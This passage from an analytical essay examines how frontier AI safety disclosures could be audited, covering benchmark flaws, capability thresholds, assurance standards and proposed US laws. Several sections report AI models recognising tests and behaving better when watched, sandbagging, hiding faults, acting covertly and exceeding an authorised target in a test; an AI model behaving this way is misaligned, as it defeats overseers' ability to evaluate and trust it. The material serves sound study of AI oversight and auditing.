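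Both scores are correct. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, uses the first harness to compare models on equal terms and the second to see how a model performs with features its developer designed for it. A safety test should normally measure the latter, because an attacker has no reason to choose weaker software. But the two scores are easy to confuse. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the press widely compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the first harness. The outlet admitted making the same comparison.

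Developers' incentives also depend on the kind of test. A company gains from a high score on a puzzle benchmark, but a high score on a cyber test can oblige it to add expensive safeguards. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* argued that the official harness for that puzzle benchmark had understated GPT-5.6 Sol's ability.

### Errors in the tests themselves

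SWE-bench Verified contains 500 software problems from real projects. A model solves a problem if its code passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 problems that one of the company's older models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82. Some hidden tests required a particular function name that the instructions never mentioned, so they rejected working code.

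If nobody could solve those 82 problems honestly, a perfect model would score at most about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so the benchmark had little room left to measure improvement.

Another fault pushed scores up. OpenAI found that models from three companies could reproduce parts of the problems or solutions from memory, which meant the models had seen them in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. No simple correction to the overall score can fix both faults, because they work in opposite directions and affect each model differently.

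OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the newer benchmark's 731 public tasks were also broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher counted 200 broken tasks, while human engineers who reviewed the same suspect tasks counted 249, so even the check on the benchmark was only moderately reliable. The best models already passed 80.3% of the tasks, so they must have passed some of the broken ones, perhaps because some hidden tests accepted incomplete work.

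OpenAI deserves credit for publishing both audits, particularly the one that contradicted its own advice. But the audits covered public benchmarks, which outsiders could inspect. A company's private cyber tests may contain similar errors that the public cannot look for.

### From capability to safety

These benchmarks measure what a model can do, not whether it is safe. Capability matters for safety because a model that cannot carry out an attack does not need safeguards to prevent one. Developers have built their frameworks on this reasoning. Anthropic described its original policy as a set of "if-then" commitments to introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain capability.

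Under such a rule, a small error matters most near the threshold. If the true success rate in the constructed example is 11% and a faulty test gives 9%, the developer releases the model without the extra safeguards. If the true rate is 9% and the test gives 11%, the developer spends money on safeguards that its framework did not require.

As models improve, it gets harder for developers to argue that a model is safe because it is too weak to do serious damage. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, announced that the model had met the company's highest threshold for cyber capability. Once a developer has conceded that a model could do serious damage, its claim that the model is safe depends on whether the safeguards work.

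Safeguards are harder to measure because they have to withstand people trying to defeat them. Suppose testers make *n* independent attempts to get past a safeguard and all fail. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for *p* of about 3/*n*. After 1,000 failed attempts, the success rate could still be 0.3%, which would allow about 3,000 successes in a million attempts.

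Even that limit applies only if real attackers behave like the testers. Real attackers can learn from failed attempts, and one who finds a method that works can post it online for others to copy. Anthropic expects its protections against chemical and biological misuse to keep meeting its recommended standard, but says it can't guarantee this against "continually adaptive attackers". Developers also use several safeguards at once, such as filters, account bans and protection against theft of the model's weights, and have no obvious way to combine them into one score.

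### When a model recognises a test

Models increasingly recognise when somebody is testing them. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with contributions from more than 100 experts, concluded that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI found that believing they were in a test made models act covertly less often.

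Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests as tests and breaks no rules in them. In the other 20%, as in real use, it breaks its rules 5% of the time. Testers would observe a violation rate of 0.2 × 5%, or 1%. If the model recognised every test, they would observe no violations, whatever it did in real use. A bad result would still be evidence of a problem, but a clean result would be much weaker evidence of safety.

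The same problem affects capability tests if a model deliberately performs badly, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's framework proposes either finding ways to draw out the model's full ability or assuming a cautious upper limit for it. The second option is prudent, but the limit would be partly a matter of judgment.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test to see whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. This may well show a real improvement, but it could also mean that Astra is better at recognising the test.

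METR had described this difficulty three months earlier. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had detected and reported it. METR added that it might worry more about a later model with far fewer visible faults, since that model could have learned to hide them. METR thinks an ordinary pre-release test cannot settle whether a model is hiding faults, because testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

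### Thresholds that only sound alike

Each developer has written its own capability thresholds, so they do not share a common scale. The table compares Anthropic's policy of July 2026 with OpenAI's framework of April 2025.

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | The model significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and then use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | **High:** the model gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, to create known threats |
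| New chemical or biological weapons | The model lets a well-funded team do work that would otherwise need one of a few hundred leading specialists, with possible harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse | **Critical:** the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can itself make a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | **High:** the model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically. **Critical:** the model does this for unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |

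A model that could use laboratory robots to make a known, regulated pathogen without human help would reach OpenAI's Critical level. Under Anthropic's policy, it would probably cross only the threshold for known weapons, because the pathogen is not new.

The consequences also differ, so treating the second row as one shared grade would misrepresent what each company has promised. OpenAI's framework requires it to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic commits to maintaining at least its existing set of protections at both of its chemical and biological thresholds, and would apply them to more kinds of use at the higher one.

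The definitions also leave out quantities that a tester would need. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, points out that OpenAI's High biological level could refer to a model that helps 0.01% of novices or one that helps all of them. One level can also cover very different models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats the company's flagship, mid-priced and cheapest models as High both for cyber risk and for biological and chemical risk.

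The cyber row has no Anthropic equivalent, so readers cannot use the two policies to compare Astra's Critical rating with an Anthropic model. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI based its first warning about Astra on test results and expert assessments. The rating did not come from a pass mark, and OpenAI's definition does not specify how many systems count as "many" or how well defended they must be.

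Numerical thresholds alone would not provide an agreed measure. OpenAI and Anthropic both have one for AI that speeds up AI research. One of OpenAI's tests for its Critical level is whether a model produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains this for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the overall rate of AI progress. A model could triple that rate and cross Anthropic's threshold without crossing OpenAI's.

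Developers also change their thresholds. Anthropic revised its definition for new chemical and biological weapons in May 2026 and its definition for automated research in April and July. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its whole framework by August. Updating a poor definition is better than keeping it, but "below the threshold" in March may not mean the same thing in September.

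### How much risk is too much

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's framework gives a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Anthropic recommends that developers present a strong argument that their models will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. An auditor could accept every test result and still disagree with the company about what "sufficiently" or "significantly" means.

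Until 2024, Anthropic specified its tests in advance. It stopped because, it argued, fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. These are good reasons, given what happened to SWE-bench. But a developer that chooses its tests after seeing the model has more freedom to choose ones the model will pass. Anthropic concedes that organisations may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and recommends that third parties eventually decide which arguments are adequate. Those third parties would also need a legal standard for acceptable risk.

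### What standards bodies and governments have agreed

Existing standards are mostly about process. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage AI, including how it assigns responsibility and assesses risks. A certifier can check that a company follows these procedures. But the standard contains no test for dangerous capabilities and no limit on risk, so a certified company could still release a dangerous model.

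America's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Organisations that use this voluntary framework choose their own metrics and document the risks that they cannot measure. That documentation would be useful to an auditor, since companies rarely disclose the gaps in their knowledge.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is more specific. It settles much of what to measure by requiring signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It also requires valid and reproducible evaluations that try to draw out a model's full abilities. However, each signatory defines its own risk tiers and decides which risks it will accept. Two companies could run different tests, accept different levels of risk and both comply.

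Government AI institutes have done more work on measurement itself. Britain's AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, free software that lets different organisations run the same test in the same way. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes reported on a joint test of one of Meta's models, and warned that small differences in method could affect the results. Shared software should make tests more reliable, but it does not ensure that they measure what they are meant to measure.

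The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, publishes guidance on how developers assess dangerous capabilities but does not bind its members to common tests or thresholds. The *International AI Safety Report* assesses the scientific evidence but does not set a standard.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own metrics and criteria instead of only checking the developer's choices. This would make it harder for a company to pick a test set-up that makes its model look safer than it is. Two auditors could also reach different conclusions about the same model, at least until the profession agrees on some common tests.

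### OpenAI's proposal for a shared measure

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. As a shared measure of progress it suggested perplexity, alongside other evaluations, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave to each of the *N* pieces of text that actually came next, then

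perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*)

A model that gives every correct piece a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If that probability rises to one in five, the perplexity falls to 5.

Perplexity takes little computation, and the same model on the same text should give almost the same answer each time. Its validity is much more doubtful, because two models could predict text equally well while only one had learned to attack computer networks. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published figures for its own models, but calculated them on its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

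OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, as Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported. Reliable monitoring is more directly related to safety than perplexity is, but it is harder to measure because the model may hide the behaviour a monitor has to catch. OpenAI had a practical reason for wanting a common standard, because when it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, it did not know whether its rivals were applying comparable ones. Its proposal gives no perplexity value for the first limit and leaves open how anyone would enforce it.

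## What an auditor can conclude without agreed metrics

An auditor who has to sign a report next year can check many claims in a safety disclosure even if developers have not agreed on a measure of safety. For example, a careful auditor can establish as a matter of fact whether a model succeeded in 6 of 200 runs. Deciding whether the model is safe enough to sell also requires a judgment about how much risk people should accept. Accountants have long given opinions on matters other than financial accounts, and their rules help show which claims about AI an auditor can responsibly sign.

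### When a rule is fit to judge by

The main international rules for this work are in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). The IAASB writes standards for accountants, but other professionals may also use this one if the ethics and quality control rules they follow are at least as demanding.

Before accepting a job, the auditor must decide whether the criteria are suitable, meaning they have five qualities. The table applies these qualities to the constructed example's 10% rule for extra safeguards, assuming that the framework names the test but not the set-up.

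| Quality | What it means | The 10% rule |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The results help readers make decisions | Met, for readers worried about cyberattacks |
| Completeness | The results leave out nothing that could reasonably affect those decisions | Not met if the company can ignore a set-up |
| Reliability | Different auditors would get reasonably consistent results | Not met: one set-up gives 3%, the other 14% |
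| Neutrality | The results are free from bias | Doubtful if the company picks the set-up after seeing the results |
| Understandability | Readers can understand the results | Met only if the company explains the test |

The rule fails even though it contains a precise number. The developer could fix most of the problem by adding the sentence "The highest result in any set-up counts." Two auditors with the same records would then reach the same answer, even if one of them thought 10% was far too lax.

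The IAASB also excludes vague descriptions of expectations as suitable criteria. OpenAI's commitment to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm would probably not qualify on its own. Auditors can normally presume that criteria set by law are suitable. If a company wrote the criteria specifically for the audit, the auditor must reject them if they would produce a misleading report.

When only part of a disclosure has suitable criteria, the auditor can report on that part and tell readers that the report does not cover the rest. This option is useful for AI, but a developer could abuse it by asking for an opinion only on the test with its best results. The IAASB's guidance suggests considering whether the company is leaving out more significant activities with worse outcomes. An auditor hired to check only one test set-up would therefore have good reason to ask about others.

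### How sure the auditor has to be

An auditor can give reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong opinion acceptably low, then states a positive opinion, such as "The developer followed its framework in all material respects." For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk of being wrong, and words the opinion negatively, as in "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the developer did not follow its framework."

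In the example, an auditor giving limited assurance might interview the test team and check the totals, but read few of the transcripts. The auditor must warn readers in its report that the assurance is substantially lower. It must also still follow up any warning sign. If an interviewee mentioned a second set-up, the auditor would have to investigate until it could decide whether the model report was materially wrong.

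Neither the Illinois act nor the FRONTIER Act specifies whether its compliance audit must give limited or reasonable assurance. The word "audit" suggests reasonable assurance. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) notes that audits typically give more assurance than reviews. But a developer could buy limited assurance and argue that it had complied with the law. Legislators could prevent this by writing "reasonable assurance" into the audit clause.

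An auditor can also report findings without giving an opinion. Accountants call this an agreed-upon procedures engagement, and the IAASB does not count it as assurance. The client and auditor agree on exact steps, and the auditor reports what happened, leaving readers to draw their own conclusions. For example, the auditor might report, "We ran the test 200 times in the company's set-up, and the model succeeded in 7 runs."

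This approach suits a field with few suitable criteria, because the auditor doesn't have to decide what 7 successes mean. Its weakness is that the client helps choose the steps, and the auditor has no duty to look for other set-ups unless that step is on the list. This kind of report would also not meet the Illinois act's requirement that the auditor describe whether the developer has substantially complied.

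### When evidence is missing

A developer may refuse to hand over records, or may have deleted them. In either case the auditor faces a scope limitation, which is a gap in the evidence it needs. Under IAASB rules, it must choose a response according to how much the gap could matter:

- If the possible effect is material but confined to one area, it gives a qualified conclusion, such as "Except for the cyber tests, whose records we could not see, the developer followed its framework."
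- If the gap could affect the report as a whole, it disclaims a conclusion, meaning that it states that it cannot give one.
- It may also withdraw, if the law allows.

If the evidence for a reasonable assurance opinion is missing, the auditor cannot switch to a weaker, limited assurance report at the developer's request. The IAASB expressly rules out switching for that reason. If the auditor foresees, before accepting the job, that limits imposed by the developer will prevent any conclusion, it should not accept the job as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it to.

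Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without good reason. They cite the international and American standards on modified audit opinions as precedents, but those standards do not quite support the proposal. They treat missing evidence as a reason to qualify or withhold an opinion, not as proof that the accounts are wrong. An adverse inference would deter refusals more strongly than a qualified or withheld opinion, but it would be unfair to a developer whose lawyers had a sound reason to object. Auditors and developers would therefore need a quick way to settle disputes, which Brundage and colleagues also propose.

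Under ISAE 3000, the auditor must also ask the company to confirm in writing that it has provided all the relevant information it knows of. If the company refuses, the auditor must reconsider how far to trust everything else the company has said. An American auditor who follows the standard would ask for this statement even though neither audit clause requires it.

### Four kinds of claim

The claims in safety disclosures fall roughly into four kinds, which need different evidence.

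| Claim | Evidence that would settle it | Does it need an agreed metric? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer ran a test and got this result | Logs, transcripts, the exact model version, a repeat of the test | No, only a fixed test and scoring rule |
| The report omits nothing material | A full list of tests, computing records, interviews, the company's written confirmation | No, but it needs a rule for what is material |
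| The developer followed its framework | The framework, records of decisions and their dates, interviews | No, if the framework's rules are specific |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | No evidence is enough by itself | Yes, and an agreed limit as well |

Checking the reported 3% takes surprisingly little work. Suppose the developer wrongly scored some successes as failures. To hide a true rate of 10%, it would have to have mislabelled 14 of the 194 runs it called failures. If the auditor rereads 40 of the 194, chosen at random, the chance of missing all 14 is

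(154/194) × (153/193) × … × (141/181) ≈ 3.5%

So the auditor would have a 96.5% chance of finding at least one. The review would take less than seven hours at ten minutes per transcript. The auditor could also repeat the test, but should not expect exactly 6 successes. If the true rate is 3%, a new set of 200 runs will produce between 2 and 11 successes more than 95% of the time. The auditor also has to check that the company tested the version it released, because a correct count for another version would be weak evidence about the product.

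Establishing that the model report omits nothing material is harder. The IAASB counts an omission as a misstatement, but an auditor can never prove that no other test exists, and can only search where one would leave a trace. The auditor then has to decide whether anything it finds is material. This is easy in the example because the second result, 14%, is on the other side of the company's own 10% threshold. If it had been 8%, two sensible auditors might disagree about whether readers needed to know.

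The framework is ambiguous about which set-ups count. If they all do, the developer should have added safeguards before release, but if only the first does, it did what it promised. Other frameworks contain rules that would be even harder for an auditor to apply. Homewood and colleagues note that some companies define acceptable risk partly by what their competitors have released. An auditor would then need evidence about a rival's model to decide whether its own client had complied.

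More records would not settle whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The auditor could learn exactly how the model behaved in all 400 runs and still not know how many criminals would use it, how much damage they would do, or how much of that damage society should tolerate in return for a better model. The auditor can check whether the developer's argument is consistent and whether the evidence supports each step, but to judge whether the risk is acceptable, it needs somebody with the authority to set a limit on that risk.

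### An opinion the auditor could sign

Suppose the auditor has obtained the records of both set-ups, read all 28 successful transcripts from the second, and found no cheating. Under the Illinois act, it could sign this:

> We audited the company's compliance with section 10 of the act, including the statements about cyberattacks in its model report.
>
> 1. In our opinion, the model report correctly states that the model succeeded in 6 of 200 runs in the set-up it describes.
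>
> 2. In our opinion, the model report is materially misleading because it omits a second set-up of the same test, in which the model succeeded in 28 of 200 runs. We found no fault in the second set-up that would explain this result. We found no other omitted cyber tests, but our checks on this point give only limited assurance.
>
> 3. The company's framework requires extra safeguards for a model that succeeds in at least 10% of runs, but does not specify which set-up counts. We therefore give no opinion on whether the company followed this rule. If the second set-up counts, the company did not follow it.
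>
> 4. In our opinion, the company substantially complied with section 10, except for the matters in paragraphs 2 and 3.
>
> 5. We did not assess whether the model's remaining risk is acceptable, so this report is not an opinion that the model is safe.

The company could contest paragraph 2 under the act's good-faith exception, and a court would have to decide. But the Attorney General would have a clear finding to start from. That finding does not depend on an agreed measure of cyber risk, because the auditor compared the company's statement with the company's own records and threshold. The IAASB allows separate conclusions with different levels of assurance in one report, so the auditor can be firm about the 28 successes and cautious about whether other tests exist.

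### What "generally accepted" refers to

The Illinois General Assembly requires the auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, generally accepted auditing standards are rules for auditing financial statements. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which writes them for audits of private companies, has separate standards for opinions on other matters, such as compliance with a law. Neither set includes methods for testing an AI model for dangerous capabilities.

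There is no comparable body of rules for AI safety. Brundage and colleagues say the standards for outside assessments are at an early stage. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations, has published a first standard, AEF-1, which Brundage and colleagues cite for its rules on independence, conflicts of interest and the terms of access. A standard like this helps an auditor negotiate a contract, but it doesn't help the auditor decide whether 3% or 14% better describes the model.

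The most sensible reading of the Illinois phrase is that it governs how the auditor works. The auditor should gather enough evidence, follow up contradictions, record its reasons and disclose gaps. Auditors in many fields already accept these rules, so the phrase has meaning even without an agreed measure of safety. For example, the auditor could not ignore the 14% result just because the client called it research. ISAE 3000 requires the auditor to consider all relevant evidence, whether or not that evidence supports the company's statement.

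The U.S. House of Representatives bill uses looser wording for its compliance audit: "generally accepted auditing approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods". This leaves more room for the methods of AI evaluators, who don't usually follow accounting standards. It also makes a bad audit harder to challenge, because there is little established practice to compare it with.

A dedicated AI standard could eventually fill the gap, as one has for sustainability reports. ISAE 3000 is general, while the new ISSA 5000 covers sustainability information for periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026, according to an explanatory note from IAASB (2025). An AI standard would probably have to rely heavily on specialists. ISAE 3000 already requires an auditor to check an expert's competence and objectivity and to understand the expert's field well enough to evaluate the work. IAASB (2026) has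 amended its rules on outside experts for assurance work that begins on or after December 15, 2026. An accounting firm that hired an AI laboratory's former staff to read test logs would have to follow these rules.

In its guide to the Illinois act, the law firm Cooley describes AI audits as verifying "the actual effectiveness of risk mitigation measures". The act itself is narrower. It requires the company's framework to describe how the company reviews whether its safeguards are adequate, so an auditor must check that the company carried out the review it described but does not have to agree with the result.

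### Do the benefits outweigh the risk?

Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act would require an independent verification organization (IVO) to make the judgment that a compliance auditor can avoid. The bill's test, that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, takes the probability and size of both into account. As a simple formula, the model passes if

*B* > *q* × *L*

where *B* is the expected benefit, *q* is the probability of a catastrophe and *L* is the harm it would do.

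Suppose the expected benefits of the model in the example are $2 billion, and a successful attack on a power grid would cost $100 billion. The model passes if the chance of such an attack is below 2%. One IVO estimates the chance at 0.5%, which gives an expected harm of $500 million, and approves the model. Another estimates it at 4%, which gives an expected harm of $4 billion, and rejects the model. They can disagree even if both accept that the model succeeded in 14% of its runs, because no established method converts that figure into the probability of a catastrophe.

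The benefits are just as hard to estimate, and the bill's definition does not say how to value a life or whether to count the developer's profits. It also compares total benefits with total harms, which could let cheap safeguards go unused. For example, a model with $2 billion of benefits and $500 million of expected harm passes even if the developer doesn't buy a $10 million safeguard that would halve the harm. The bill lets the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security set minimum requirements for assessments by regulation, so she or he could improve the test by requiring developers to adopt any safeguard that reduces expected harm by more than it costs.

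Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, panels of experts on particular dangers could advise the Under Secretary on whether to approve the metrics and methods that each IVO proposes in its licence application. An IVO could lose its licence if it materially departed from its approved plan or if new technology made its methods obsolete. The IVO would therefore have to commit to its methods before it saw the model's results, so it could not easily drop a set-up because the score was embarrassing.

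The licence would not create an agreed metric, because the Under Secretary could approve two plans that lead to different conclusions about the same model. Under the bill, however, the Under Secretary may order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate an earlier one. If officials used this power regularly, they would learn which methods produce consistent results and could gradually turn the best ones into common requirements.

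Readers outside government might learn less. The IAASB expects criteria to be available to the people who will use a report, but the bill's licensing provisions do not require anyone to publish an IVO's approved plan. Each assessment report must describe the methods used, but the developer could redact some of that description from the public version.

### Four levels of assurance for AI

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how deeply an auditor has looked. Their cost estimates are very uncertain, and their dates for the two highest levels assume that significant investment starts soon.

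| Level | Length and cost | Main access | What it can find | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; key staff | Dangers that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Possible now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to model internals; samples of logs; computing and decision records; interviews across teams | Carelessness; selective reporting of good test results | Early to mid-2026 |
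| AAL-3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models; all relevant staff; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

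An auditor at AAL-1 takes most of what the company says at face value. In the example, it might confirm the 3% and never hear of the second set-up. It could still build a better set-up of its own and discover that the model is more capable than the company reported, but it would not know that the company already knew this. An auditor at AAL-2 can detect selective reporting, among other problems, because it samples logs and interviews staff from several teams. But it still assumes that its samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving it.

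Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Cost should not prevent this, since a $1 million audit would be 0.01% of the $10 billion turnover of the developer in the example. Access is the bigger obstacle. OpenAI's embedded assessments are similar in length to an AAL-2 audit, but each assessor gets only partial access.

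The Illinois access clause could support an AAL-2 audit if the auditor negotiated interviews, and the FRONTIER Act's clause for IVOs could support parts of AAL-3. Neither requires a particular level. An Illinois audit could therefore take three weeks at one developer and nine months at another, and both would have the same name. Auditors should state the level in the first line of their reports.

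These levels describe how confident an auditor can be about the facts. They don't supply a limit on risk.

### How much more do auditors find with deeper access?

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that auditors need more than "black-box" access, which only lets them send a model questions and read its answers. "White-box" access also lets them inspect and alter the model's internal workings, for example by training it further to see whether it has hidden abilities. Casper and colleagues also argued for "outside-the-box" access to training data, documents and the developer's own test results. They drew on earlier research showing that attacks that use a model's internals are often more effective than those that don't. They did not measure how many more problems a team of auditors would find with greater access.

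In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to exploit flaws in the software that scored its answers, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the hidden aim. The fourth, which could only query the model, did not. This is encouraging, but only one team worked without deeper access. The other three had both weights and data, so we can't tell from their success which helped more.

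*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute and other organisations, tested whether auditors could detect models that deliberately performed badly. One team prepared five models, some of which did this, and another team could not reliably tell which. Black-box methods failed on models that convincingly imitated a weaker model. Methods that used the models' internals looked more promising. Further training on a single correct example brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so a jump in the score did not prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately.

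For *AuditBench* (2026), Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with hidden behaviours and had an AI agent investigate them with different tools. The agent did best with tools that only queried the model, particularly those that used other models to write varied questions. Tools for examining the models' internals sometimes helped, but several that worked well on their own did not help the agent much.

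These experiments support a right to deeper access, but they do not show that auditors who have it will find every fault. Researchers planted the faults in the models they used, so the results cannot show how often auditors would find natural faults in a commercial model. The experiments also do not test the problem in the example, where staff had run a second set-up and left it out of the report. An auditor could not learn this from the model's weights and would need access to the company's records and people, which Casper and colleagues called outside-the-box access. Legislators who have to choose should secure outside-the-box access first, because it would help even an auditor with no expertise in model internals.

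### Companies that write their own tests

A compliance audit can reward vague rules. Suppose the developer in the example sees the auditor's report and replaces its 10% threshold with a promise to add safeguards if a model shows "significantly elevated cyber capability". Next year, the same model scores 14% again. The developer says this is not significantly elevated, and the auditor has no clear rule for disputing that. A rival that keeps a 10% threshold and breaches it once gets a worse report.

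Auditors who follow the IAASB's standards should reject a rule this vague as unsuitable and refuse to give a clean opinion on it. A company that wanted a clean opinion would have to write a more precise rule. But if the law requires the engagement, the IAASB lets an auditor accept it despite unsuitable criteria, as long as the report does not claim to comply with IAASB standards, and an auditor who wants the fee might do so.

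The law can also set minimum contents for a framework. The Illinois act lists ten subjects that a framework must address, so a company cannot leave one out, but it can still write something very weak under each heading. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would be stronger if the Under Secretary used it well. It requires regulations on minimum framework requirements within 180 days of enactment and a yearly review of them. The regulations could require every threshold to name a test, the set-ups that count and the minimum number of runs, without setting one pass mark for the whole industry.

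An auditor can also turn vague promises into steps it can check. Homewood and colleagues describe three approaches. The auditor can use the framework as written, which takes little work but leaves any ambiguity in place. It can translate the framework into a list of controls and check whether the company has each one. Or it can translate the framework into processes and grade how mature each has become. In the example, a suitable control would be: "Before release, the head of testing gives the release committee the results of every cyber test in every set-up." The auditor could check this from the committee's papers. But if the auditor writes the controls itself, it is partly writing the rules, so it should publish them for other auditors to criticise.

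Comparing companies would put further pressure on those with vague frameworks. Every audit report could state the company's threshold, the tests it ran, the number of set-ups and the highest result. Readers could then see, for example, that one developer acts at 10%, another acts at 40%, and a third has no threshold. The figures would not be strictly comparable, because the companies use different tests, but a customer or journalist could still ask the third company why it has no threshold. Minimum contents and comparison would make a weak framework's flaws much easier to see, though they would not make the framework adequate.

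### When readers mistake compliance for safety

A company that passes a compliance audit will want to advertise it. "Independently audited for safety" sounds like a statement about the model, even if the auditor only checked that the company kept its promises. Homewood and colleagues warn that an inaccurate review could give people a false sense of security. An accurate review could do the same if people misunderstand it. Accountants have complained for decades of an "expectation gap" between what an audit covers and what the public thinks it covers, and their readers are far more experienced than those of AI audits will be.

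When there are no agreed metrics, the usual advice is that the auditor should disclose the limits of its work. Under ISAE 3000, the auditor's report must identify the criteria used and, where appropriate, explain any significant limits on measuring the subject. If a law prescribes the report's wording, the auditor must also consider whether readers might misunderstand it and whether an explanation would help. If an explanation would not help, the auditor should refuse the job unless the law requires it to accept. An IVO would have to describe the limits of its work, but the Illinois act does not require auditors to report what they failed to see or chose not to assess.

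Disclosure works only if people read it. The Illinois General Assembly lets the developer write the public summary, so the developer could write "The auditor found that we substantially complied" and leave the limits, stated in paragraph 5 of the example opinion, on page 40 of the redacted report. This would be hard to punish because the sentence might be true. A better rule would require the auditor to write the summary, with the limits at the top, and the developer to publish it unchanged.

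The summary should also have an expiry date. Brundage and colleagues note that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because developers often change models, filters and tools. They want certificates to lapse when the facts behind them change. An annual Illinois report could at least name the model versions it covers and warn readers that it does not apply to later ones. If the developer gave the model new hacking tools the following month, the finding of 3% would apply only to the old set-up.

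## Three audit regimes that test the idea

Three audit regimes from other industries give some evidence on how compulsory AI safety audits might work. American companies have had to publish audited accounts since the 1930s, when accountants still disagreed about many of the rules. The largest online platforms in the EU must open their records to auditors, who have no fixed standard for judging whether platforms meet some of their most important duties. New York City gives auditors of hiring software an exact formula, but they often struggle to get the data it requires.

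### American company accounts

The Securities Act of 1933 required companies selling new securities to the public to file financial statements certified by an independent accountant. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the SEC and let it require audited annual reports from listed companies. Neither act set accounting rules. The SEC could have written them, but in 1938 it chose to accept methods that had "substantial authoritative support". This left most of the rule-writing to the accountants' own body, the American Institute of Accountants, which published its first bulletins on accounting methods in 1939.

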